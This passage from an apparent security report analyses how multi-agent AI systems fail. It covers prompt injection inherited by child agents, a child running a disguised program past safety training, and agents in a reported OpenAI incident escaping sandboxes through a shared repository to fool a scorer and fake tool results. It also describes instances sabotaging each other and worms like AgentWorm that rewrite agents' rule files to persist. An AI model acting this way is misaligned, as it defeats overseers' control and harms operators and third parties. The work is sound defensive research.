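This approach depends on correct labels, and Cai and colleagues leave the labelling to future work. If a language model assigns the labels, an attacker can write text that causes it to choose the wrong one. Ordinary software could instead label text by its source, because the harness tracks whether a passage came from the user, a file or a web page.

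Even perfect labels of this kind would miss many attacks, because they show how secret a text is rather than how trustworthy it is. If the top agent reads a public bug report that contains a prompt injection, the report's correct label is "public", so the filter passes it to every child. To stop the injection, the harness would also need to label text by trustworthiness and withhold any that scores too low. Computer security has long made this distinction, with separate rules for confidentiality and integrity.

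Trust labels are also hard to carry over when the parent rewrites what it has read. Once the parent has summarised the bug report in its own words, the harness can identify the summary only as the parent's text. A cautious harness would give that text the lowest trust level of anything in the parent's context at the time. But after one visit to an outside website, everything the parent wrote would be labelled untrusted, including the tasks it wrote for its children.

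A parent that already follows an attacker's instructions can also bypass the filter by writing them into the child's task, whatever the child's memory mode. So the filter is most useful when the parent has hostile text in memory but isn't acting on it, for example because the parent ignored it or because the keyword that triggers it hasn't appeared yet.

### Tools the child doesn't need

In the version of OpenClaw that Cai and colleagues tested, a child got every tool except four for managing sessions. It could use the file system, the web browser, all installed plugins and, in this setup, the command line. The experimenters spawned a child with an opening prompt that had nothing to do with running commands. They then told it to run a program, disguised as a music file to get past the model's safety training, and to make the program start at every login. The child did both without OpenClaw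 blocking it or asking the user to confirm, and the program ran again after a restart.

The command line was off by default in this setup, so the result is less alarming for people who use OpenClaw only to answer messages. It still matters for software work, where agents can do little without a command line.

Coding agents from larger companies show a similar pattern. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all with the same language model. They ran each product five times in each of three permission modes and checked whether a child could write files outside the project's folder. In all 45 runs, the child could do so exactly when its parent could.

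Operators can narrow a child's tools, which Anthropic lists among the reasons to use child agents in Claude Code. In OpenClaw, a child's tools first go through the same policy as those of its parent, or of another agent whose configuration it uses. Then, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, the harness removes a fixed set, including the tools for scheduling jobs and for messaging other sessions, and ordinary settings can't restore them. Persistent sessions that the user can see and steer keep their messaging and session tools. Neither the shared policy nor the fixed set depends on the child's task, so if the parent has a command line and the operator hasn't set a separate limit, the child gets one even if its task doesn't need it.

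### Stopping a sibling

For the last failure, Cai and colleagues had the main agent spawn two children. BTC Reporter, a session-based child, was to report the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes, and BTC Tracker, a task-oriented child, was to update the price every ten seconds for an hour. When the experimenters told BTC Reporter to terminate BTC Tracker, it found its sibling and did so. In the migration example, a compromised worker could stop an agent that was checking its code in the same way. Cai and colleagues add that the worker could then take over the stopped agent's job.

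OpenClaw's developers had already found a flaw of this sort. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that in versions up to 2026.3.8, the harness checked a child's request to control another agent against what its parent could control, instead of against the child's own descendants. A child could therefore stop its siblings or give them new instructions. Giving them instructions is more dangerous, because the sibling would carry out the attacker's instructions with its own tools, which might be broader than the child's. Version 2026.3.11 limited each agent to controlling its own descendants.

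That limit differs slightly from the rule in Cai and colleagues' model, where only an agent's parent and the top agent may stop it. OpenClaw's version seems better for a deep tree because a first-level agent that finds a compromised grandchild can stop it without relying on the agent in between.

Cai and colleagues tested version "3.13", presumably 2026.3.13, which already had the fix. It isn't clear how BTC Reporter got around it. The paper attributes the termination to the agent's reasoning "rather than a discrete tool invocation", but reasoning alone can't end another process, so the agent must have used some tool. Since it had command-line access, it may have stopped its sibling with an ordinary system command, which the fix didn't cover.

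Permission to stop an agent is also of little use if the stop command doesn't work. Li and colleagues found that when Claude Code tried to stop a background task, it reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI did stop its tasks, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping background tasks.

### A registry of permissions

To deal with both excess tools and unauthorised termination, Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry. It would work in three steps:

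1. When an agent spawns a child, it registers the child's capabilities and tools. These follow from the child's role and can't include anything the parent lacks.
2. The entry then stays fixed for the child's lifetime, so no later prompt can widen it.
3. Whenever the child tries to use a tool, spawn an agent or stop one, software outside the model intercepts the request and lets it through only if the registry allows it.

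With such a registry, the child in the music-file experiment would have failed at its first command, because its role wouldn't have included command-line access. The registry resembles the narrowing credentials described earlier, except that the harness enforces the limit without cryptography.

Cai and colleagues state a theorem that no child can use a tool outside its registered set. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, as long as every request passes through the check. Ensuring that every request does so is the hard part in practice. In three cases, OpenClaw had a suitable restriction but left one route that avoided it. The March fix stopped children from steering or killing their siblings, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026), a child could still send messages to sessions outside its scope until version 2026.3.22. Rapid7, a security company, describes another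 gap, closed in version 2026.4.20, in which the harness added some tools to an agent's list after the permission filter had run. Until version 2026.4.22, a restricted child could also start external coding agents that were not bound by its limits on depth and number of children, as OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) records.

A list of tool names also can't restrict an agent that has a command line, since the command line can do what many other tools do. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project's folder, even in the most permissive mode. Li and colleagues asked for such a write five times with a real model. The model wrote the file through the command line all five times, four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The 64 agents at the bottom of the migration tree need a command line to run tests, so the registry would have to grant it. Only a limit on the running process,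 such as an operating-system sandbox, could then keep them to their folders.

Some details of the registry also conflict. Its entries are fixed when an agent starts, but the power to stop a child has to name that child, which doesn't exist yet. Taken literally, these rules would prevent any agent from stopping its own children. The sensible reading is that the registry grants a general power to stop agents and looks up the family tree at each request. Cai and colleagues didn't build a working prototype, which would have exposed this problem quickly.

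The fixed entries are questionable in any case. They prevent an attacker from widening a child's permissions, but they also prevent the operator from narrowing them in an emergency, so the operator would have to stop the child. It would be enough to forbid additions and allow removals. OpenClaw does something similar when one agent delegates tools to another. Before an action takes effect, it checks whether the operator has since withdrawn the permission.

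The same OpenClaw feature breaks Cai and colleagues' rule that a parent can't grant what it lacks. An operator can set up an intake agent that reads messages from strangers but can't run commands, and let it hand work to a coding agent that can. This setup keeps dangerous tools away from the agent most exposed to hostile text. But if the intake agent copies a hostile instruction into the task, the instruction reaches an agent that can run commands. OpenClaw requires the operator to name each agent that may receive work this way, so a compromised intake agent can't hand work to any others.

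### Stale snapshots

A child that starts with a copy of its parent's memory doesn't see later changes to the original. Suppose an operator finds a hostile note in the top agent's memory and deletes it five minutes after the first children started. Those children still have the note, and so may any agents they have spawned since. The same problem can occur without an attack, when a user tells the agent to delete the old library and then changes their mind. Copying less memory makes such cases rarer, but what the child receives can still go out of date.

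Cai and colleagues' demonstration tests a slightly different problem. They created a file containing the word SAFE and told the main agent to check the word, then write VERIFIED_SAFE in a second file if it was correct. Meanwhile, a child agent changed the first file to COMPROMISED. The main agent wrote VERIFIED_SAFE anyway, so the second file contained a false approval. If a resource is hard to recheck, other agents may rely on a false approval like this for a long time.

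However, in this case it was the parent that had outdated information, from an old reading of a shared file. Programmers have long known this kind of error, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on the result. None of the demonstrations shows a child obeying an instruction that its parent has since dropped, though OpenClaw's design makes that likely.

Li and colleagues measured a related fault, in which one agent overwrites another's recent edit. They tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, first replacing the model with a script to isolate the harness's behavior. Writes through the command line destroyed the newer edit in all three products. The file tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also destroyed it, but Claude Code's file tool rejected a write based on an outdated read of the file. When a real model ran the agent, the newer edit survived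 in all 99 valid runs, because the model either reread the file or appended to it. Models therefore seem to make up for the missing check most of the time, at least when no attacker is choosing the timing.

### A log of revocations

Cai and colleagues' remedy is a shared log that the system can add entries to but nobody can delete entries from. Each entry records when a segment of memory changed or when the parent revoked it. Before a child acts on a segment it inherited, it checks the log to see whether the parent has revoked that segment since the child inherited it. If so, the segment is no longer valid.

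The formula for this check looks only for revocations. But the explanation of how the log would have prevented the false approval relies on an update entry, so the main agent's old reading would have passed the check as written. The obvious fix is to make updates trigger a new check too, though this adds work whenever somebody edits a shared file.

It also matters whether the model or the software around it performs the check. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's response to a stale item may depend on the model, and they suggest a stronger version in which the software that saves files refuses any write based on outdated information. This suits the approval file well. An inherited instruction is harder to handle because the model reads it at every step with the rest of its context. To make a revoked instruction harmless, the harness has to remove it from the context before the next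 model call. If the harness only adds a note that the instruction is no longer valid, the model may follow it anyway.

Deleting the original segment may not be enough either. By the time the revocation arrives, the child may have copied the instruction into its own notes or into a task for a child of its own, and those copies belong to different segments. Li and colleagues saw a simple case of this when they deleted a memory file in each of the three coding agents and its text remained in the session record.

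The log also gives the parent control over revocations, so an attacker who has compromised the parent could revoke a legitimate instruction, such as one that forbids the children to upload the company's code. The operator could protect the most important instructions by putting them in segments that no agent can revoke.

### Other models and other frameworks

Cai and colleagues repeated their attacks with models from five more companies: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the core failures. Cai and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model "provides no meaningful security improvement". Their claim about the framework is convincing, since OpenClaw did nothing to stop the attacks whichever model was running. To show that changing the model doesn't help, they would also need to report how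 often each model complied. A model that complied once in twenty attempts would count as vulnerable, as would one that complied every time, but the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

They also examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, which spawn only task-oriented children.

| Failure | OpenClaw as tested | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full copying of memory | Present | Absent: the child starts from a prompt written for its role, though the parent may include hostile text in it |
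| Missing tool limits | Present | Present, but harder to exploit, partly because Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands |
| Stale snapshots | Present | Present: corrections don't reach a child that is already working |
| Termination by a sibling | Present | The demonstrated attack doesn't apply, because there are no session-based children |

The two frameworks are safer mainly because they do less. Neither has a rule against full copying or against stopping a sibling, so a developer who added session-based children could reintroduce both problems.

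The paper does not measure an implementation of any of the three proposed defences. Cai and colleagues argue from their model that each would have stopped the matching attack, but they give no figures for how many legitimate requests the registry would refuse or how much the log would slow the agents down. The nearest measured system they cite is CaMeL, which controls where data may flow within a single agent. It completed 67% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with provable security, so a strict design of this kind can work, but with a real loss of usefulness. The further loss for a whole tree of agents is unknown.

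Developers meanwhile have good reasons to let children inherit more. In August 2026, Anthropic turned on "fork mode" by default in interactive sessions of Claude Code. The model can now start a child with the full conversation instead of having to explain the background to it. The fork also reuses the computation already done on that text. But if the conversation contains a prompt injection that the parent ignored, every fork inherits the injection and may follow it.

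## Keeping running copies apart

A child agent that inherits nothing harmful from its parent can still pick up something harmful from the machine it runs on. If the company runs all 85 migration agents on one server, an attacker who controls one can try to reach the others through anything they share.

| What the copies share | What a compromised copy could do with it |
|---|---|
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | Exploit a flaw in it and take over the whole machine |
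| File system | Change code, settings or memory files that another copy will read |
| Network | Connect to programs the other copies are running, or send data out |
| Credentials | Act in the other copies' name |
| Caches, which keep downloaded files for reuse | Leave an altered file or a message for the next copy that looks |
| Message queues, which hold tasks and results | Read or forge another copy's messages, or flood the queue |
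| Evaluation infrastructure, such as test machines, scoring programs and logs | Fake a passing test, or hide what it did |

Containers and virtual machines mostly protect the kernel and the file system. The rest depends on which services the operator lets every copy use.

### Four kinds of barrier

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It sends the kernel a request, known as a system call, which the kernel either carries out or denies. Each kind of barrier changes what happens to these calls.

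A process sandbox runs a program on the ordinary operating system but has the kernel refuse some of its calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for the commands that agents run on a developer's Linux machine. Before a command starts, the sandbox sets which folders the command may read or write and which network ports it may use, and the kernel enforces these rules. A small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which address it tries to reach. The command still shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, and the paper's threat model excludes flaws in that kernel.

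A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the list of running programs. Two containers can each have a folder called "payments" without seeing the other's. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). The software that creates containers can also have flaws. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) describes one from 2024, since patched, that let a specially made container reach the host's files.

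gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. It intercepts the container's system calls and filters what reaches the host. Containers still share the host's kernel, but an attacker usually has to break gVisor before reaching it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. An agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from its model would hardly notice the connection delay. The slower reads would matter more to the migration agents, which run large test suites.

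A micro virtual machine (micro VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel and very few devices. The best-known program for running micro VMs is Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that the agent-hosting services E2B and Vercel Sandbox use it too. An agent that breaks the kernel inside its micro VM controls only that VM. To reach the host, it must also break Firecracker, according to the same paper. Micro VMs on one host still share its processor, memory and disk.

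This order, from weakest to strongest, is based mainly on how much code an attacker can reach. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running coding agents and found that researchers almost never compared isolation designs on a shared benchmark. *SideKernel* concedes that the comparison with process sandboxes isn't simple, because a strict policy can keep a program away from much of the kernel.

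### What the barriers cost

Published start-up times depend on what the researchers counted. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) gives 2.4 seconds because it includes both the VM's boot and the time to start a container inside it.

| Barrier | Start-up listed by Wang and Zheng | Full start-up in *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | 6 ms | Not tested |
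| Container (Docker) | 300 ms | 570 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 680 ms |
| Micro VM (Firecracker) | 100 ms | 2,400 ms |

The longer figures are more relevant to an agent, which can't work until its files and tools are ready. But even 2.4 seconds is a short wait for an agent that will run for several minutes. The delay matters much more if the harness creates a new barrier for every command. At 30 commands a minute, a 300-millisecond start-up would add nine seconds to each minute of work, while Sandlock would add about 0.2 seconds. So it makes sense to run each agent in a micro VM, and each of its commands in a process sandbox inside that VM.

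Memory is probably the larger overhead. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) relays the claim that Firecracker needs less than 5 MB of extra memory per VM. That figure leaves out most of the memory a working agent uses, since each VM also has its own kernel and file cache. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One of its machines can hold up to 800 micro VMs or 3,200 containers. Dividing the platform's total memory among its machines gives about 1.6 terabytes each, or 2 GB per micro VM and 0.5 GB per container when a machine is full. At those densities, the 85 agents would need about 170 GB in micro VMs or 42 GB in containers. Isolation doesn't account for all of this fourfold difference, because DeepSeek uses micro VMs and containers for different kinds of work.

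Micro VMs also help keep neighbours from slowing an agent down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program for 80 minutes and added a memory-hungry neighbour every ten minutes, up to seven. The program slowed down under gVisor and with no barrier, because the programs were all waiting for the same lock in the host's kernel. Under Firecracker, the neighbours had little effect once the VM had obtained its memory. With the weaker barriers, a compromised agent could slow down the other 84 without breaking any rule.

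### Limits on outgoing connections

An agent that can't escape its VM can still send the company's code to a stranger if it has open internet access. The usual remedy is to block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. DeepSeek's platform sets such rules for each sandbox, so one sandbox might be able to download Python packages but not JavaScript ones.

A list of network addresses is often too coarse, because one address can serve many customers of the same cloud provider. Wang and Zheng note that an attacker may be reachable at an address the agent needs for legitimate work. Sandlock can also check the name of the site, the page and the type of request, so it could allow downloads from a company's code server but refuse uploads. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt it to check these details, and the agent's software has to trust the proxy's certificate.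 The proxy can then read every secret that passes through it, which makes it a good target for attackers.

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agents. In *Tracekit Box*, the VM holds only a placeholder for the key. When the agent sends a request to an approved site, the proxy on the host inserts the real key in one specific part of the request. The proxy blocks the key and the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it can read, and removes the key from replies. A compromised agent can use the key while it runs, but can't easily steal it.

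Listing what is forbidden works much worse than listing what is allowed. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of banned commands that researchers found on GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

Some tasks require an agent to use private data, untrusted text and the internet together, and no single sandbox can make that combination safe. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting such a task into stages. In the migration, one stage could read public bug reports without network access, and another could contact the library's makers without seeing the reports. Only information the company chose would pass between the stages. A list of function names would be fairly safe, but a free-text summary could carry an injection.

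### The gap between checking and using

OpenClaw's false approval came from a file that changed between a check and the action that relied on it. The same problem can occur within a single program. Suppose a program asks to connect to an allowed address. The supervisor reads the address from the program's memory and approves it. Another part of the program then replaces the address before the kernel reads the memory again. The kernel connects to an address the supervisor didn't check, even though both worked as intended.

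Sandlock closes this gap by reading the address once, checking its own copy and making the connection itself from that copy. It also looks up each website name only once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the answer, because a name can lead to a harmless server during the check and to a different one a second later. As a result, a long-running agent may lose access if a legitimate site moves to a new address.

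Coding agents have had flaws of this type. Rashidi describes one in Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a project before running its code. In versions before 1.0.111, the code could run before the user answered. A related flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out the user's API keys before the user confirmed anything.

The gap between reading a file and acting on it is longer for agents than inside one program, because an agent may wait several seconds for its model in between. Any of the other 84 agents could change the file in that time. Giving each agent a private copy of the files removes most of this risk. Sandlock can hold back a command's changes until the program that started the command accepts or discards them. In the migration, each parent could then compare its children's changes before combining them, and ordinary software could detect two edits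 to the same line.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and intended them to work alone. Two investigators from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the case with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

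The agents had separate sandboxes, but they shared a package repository, an internal store of installable software. METR reports that the repository didn't separate its users' activity, so agents could see signs of other agents at work. Any agent with permission to install packages could also leave messages there. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads also used the same credential to access the repository.

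The repository also had a route to the internet that the sandboxes lacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's network controls stopped an agent that tried to connect directly, but agents then reached the internet through the repository. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

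Many of the agents were stuck. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for the answers to the tasks.

Contact with other agents changed how the agents behaved. Some handed out assignments, and others risked ruining their own task to learn something useful to the group. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% joined the attack. Without the board, each of these agents would have had to find its own way to cheat.

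The repository also connected agents that never ran at the same time. Resetting a container erased the agent's recent memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found keys that earlier agents had left in the repository's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Operators therefore have to clear a shared store between runs or give each run its own.

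Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings about the channel. Agents had been leaving notes for each other in the repository since May, during training. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an evaluation that was using the repository as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the repository offline and removed the shared credential from new workloads. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages through a repository again. Removing the credential had changed how agents logged in, but they could still write where other agents could read.

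A stronger barrier around each agent wouldn't have stopped the message board either. Two agents did gain control of the virtual machine beneath their sandbox, but that was on 9 July, a day after the board started. OpenAI responded in part by requiring all these workloads to run in micro VMs. It also removed the repository and at first blocked all outgoing connections, which addressed this failure more directly. High-risk workloads now have separate network limits at the sandbox and for the whole cluster of machines, so an agent that gets past the sandbox's limit is still restricted by the cluster's.

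METR also found faked tool results in 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied from the incident. All appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Both claims can be true only if METR's transcripts came from a different record than those logs. Either way, software that the agents can't reach should write the logs.

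METR's counts are estimates because it spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. The evidence for a large shared channel is still strong, because METR had the messages themselves and OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its own report.

It's less clear how often this would happen elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the models ran with reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, its production harness and instructions cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but an attacker who controls an agent can replace its instructions, so isolation has to work without them.

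### Instances with conflicting goals

Agents can also harm each other without an attacker or an impossible task. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran three instances of the same model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. The team told each instance to migrate a program on a fourth machine from Python to another language. Each had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The team ran 120 such episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

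The instances soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some of the malicious code could copy itself. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the study, either ended with one instance locking out the others or never ended.

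Newer models did better. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, often after the instances had explained their conflicting instructions to each other. However, the Mythos models often locked the other instances out before they agreed to a truce, and a more capable model can do a lot of damage in that time.

The separate virtual machines didn't help, because the conflict was on the fourth machine, where the instances could remove each other's access even though the task required only permission to edit the program. The researchers designed the test so that the three instances couldn't all succeed. The results therefore don't show how often agents come into conflict in practice, though Anthropic says the test was inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. A similar conflict could arise in the 85-agent migration if two parents told their children to convert the same shared file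 in different ways. Giving each file a single owner would prevent this.

### Which channels to leave open

The safest copies would share nothing, but they couldn't help each other. Anthropic compared two ways to search open-source software for security flaws. Mythos Preview agents that worked independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (units of text a model processes). A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 using 27 million tokens, or about three times as many per token. This comparison favours the group because about half of its finds were in parts of the code that the independent agents weren't told to search. Within the same parts, the two methods found flaws at about the same rate per token. But only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group found flaws that the independent agents missed.

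Closing a channel can also cause new problems. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. If the agents could have agreed on a queue, they would have had no reason to flood the system.

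Closing every channel is also hard, because anything that one agent can change and another can see may carry information between them. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching the public listings.

OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, and it trains its models to use an official collaboration tool. It believes this training taught some models to look for unofficial channels when the tool wasn't available. An approved channel is therefore useful but won't necessarily keep agents away from unofficial ones.

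For the migration, the company could give each agent its own copy of the code and its own credentials, which a proxy would hold outside the sandbox. Agents could download packages from a store that is read-only to them and hides what other agents have downloaded. Tasks and reports would go through a queue in which each agent can write only to its parent and its children. Two distant agents that had to agree on the name of a shared function could use a common ancestor or a forum that the company records. The final tests would run on a machine that no agent can change.

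A record of a channel is useful only if somebody acts on it, as the alert of 27 June shows. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. At the pace Prakash measured, an agent could complete about 1,300 exchanges in that hour. It would be safer if the software cut the channel as soon as it raised a serious alert, and staff then decided whether to reopen it.

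## How a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent

The channels that carry tasks and reports between the migration agents can also carry a malicious instruction. If the instruction tells each agent to pass it on, it becomes a worm, which is malware that spreads by copying itself from one victim to the next. Ordinary computer worms spread by exploiting flaws in software, but a worm in a network of agents can be a prompt injection a few paragraphs long that the agents copy and send to each other.

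### The cycle of infection

The attack repeats four steps:

1. An agent reads the payload, the malicious content that the attack delivers. It may arrive in a message, a web page or a file.
2. The agent adopts the payload, meaning that its model acts on the text as an instruction.
3. The agent stores the payload in a file that the harness will load into its context again.
4. In a later session, the agent passes the payload to a peer, where the cycle starts again.

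Most contexts are short-lived, and an agent that adopts a payload without storing it can pass it on only until its session ends. If the agent writes the payload into its standing instructions, every later session starts with it, and so does any child agent that inherits those instructions.

Most payloads also contain an action, such as deleting files or contacting the attacker. The payload can spread without that action, so a network can fill up with infected agents before any of them does visible harm.

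### From Morris II to AgentWorm

Morris II, an early example that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented in 2024, attacked email assistants that search stored emails for relevant text before replying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems store incoming text word for word, so nobody has to persuade the model to keep it. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Morris II gained no lasting control over the assistant and stopped spreading once searches no longer returned the poisoned email. Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari described Prompt Infection, in which an injected instruction passes from one language model to another inside a multi-agent system.

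AgentWorm is designed to take lasting control of an agent. Zhang and colleagues tested it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. An OpenClaw agent keeps its operating rules in a file that it can edit. At the start of every session, the harness loads this file into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the beginning of the context. AgentWorm gets the agent to add to the file a startup step that runs the attacker's action and a rule that makes the agent share the payload whenever it replies to someone.

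An infected agent can pass the payload to a new agent by linking to a web page that contains it, recommending a malicious skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or writing it out in a message. The researchers infected one agent by hand and left it to infect a second, allowing up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each. They counted a success only if the second agent stored the payload, ran the harmful action after a restart, and then included the payload in its reply to a routine request. Across 2,250 trials, with five models and three kinds of harmful action, AgentWorm succeeded 63% of the time.

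| Model | Web page | Skill | Message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The five models differ so much that the 63% depends more on which models were chosen than on how agents behave in general. Malicious skills worked best overall, even against GLM-5, which usually resisted malicious web pages and messages but accepted nine skills in ten.

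Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could retry. The success rate against Kimi-K2.5 rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% within three attempts, and against DeepSeek-V3.2 it rose from 54% to 78%. A company that tests its agents with a single hostile message will therefore overestimate their resistance.

The researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times each, and the payload stayed in the file every time. In longer chains, capped at five hops, the payload travelled 4.8 hops on average through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through messages. Agents that spread it through skills or web pages only had to share a name or a link, so the content never changed. Agents that wrote it out in messages tended to paraphrase it, and its instructions became vaguer and less commanding with each hop.

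Restricting the commands that agents could run blocked the harmful action but didn't stop the malicious instruction from spreading. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the action failed every time, but agents still stored the payload in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. An operator who watched only for dangerous commands would miss the spread.

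The Hermes framework has the same weakness as OpenClaw, even though it scans skills for suspicious commands before installing them. Its scanner blocked the original payloads, but the researchers reworded them to get past it and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5. The skill route worked 91% of the time on OpenClaw with the same model.

### Six agents on a coding project

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos et al., August 2026) studies a broader kind of spread. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. A mind virus may involve a harmful action, but it can also be a harmless enthusiasm.

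The researchers didn't know in advance which texts would spread, so they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write a pool of candidates. They tested how well each one spread, and the model rewrote the best ones for the next round. They used Kimi K2.5 because Claude models refused the task.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. One started with the payload in its system prompt and could only send messages. The other five could also run commands and edit files. Before the session ended, these five received a message from the harness that their contexts were about to disappear, and they could save notes. A language model read the notes and counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly advocated the idea in the payload. This strict test can miss an agent that adopts an idea without writing it down, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek V3.2 and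 one of the ideas.

Two mild ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, generally spread on every model tested. The two harmful ideas were world dominance by one country and AI dominance over humans. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash also adopted the idea of AI dominance, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 didn't.

Even a mild idea can stop agents from doing their assigned work. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents drifted from their coding tasks to a system for translating whale calls, and planned to contact researchers about it. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents that had adopted the idea of AI dominance dropped their tasks, wrote programs to insert their manifesto into other files, and changed a startup file so that the message would reappear. An agent also probed the cloud server's internal settings, which happened in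 only 1 of 20 runs. Attempts to spread the message and make it persist were much more common. Agents often discussed isolating or "purging" those that hadn't adopted the idea, including in conversations where neither agent had started with it.

The layout of the network made a large difference. In a second arrangement, the infected agent could message only one other agent, which could message the remaining four. The payloads rarely got past that intermediate agent. In the open arrangement, the original agent did much of the persuading itself and could repeat its message for the whole session. The high rates there are therefore better evidence of how well one persistent agent can persuade others than of whether an infection can sustain itself.

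### Chains of agents whose context is wiped

To test that, Papadopoulos and colleagues built chains of short meetings between agents. Each agent could edit a memory file, which started empty, and a standing file copied from OpenClaw's defaults, which the harness loaded into the agent's system prompt. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns. The harness then wiped their contexts but kept their files. If the second agent's files now contained the payload and an instruction to spread it, that agent went on to meet another clean agent.

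Ideas could survive ten hops, but they often changed as each agent retold them in its own words and mixed them with the helpful character described in its standing file. A payload about American dominance turned into advice about how much agents depend on Linux and a common type of processor. A payload about the rights of AI systems lost its political content and became a custom of greeting the next agent respectfully. These weakened versions spread just as well as the originals.

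The payloads that kept their meaning did so because they included instructions to copy them exactly. This solution emerged from the breeding process on its own, and it resembles the way AgentWorm's links and skills avoid paraphrase.

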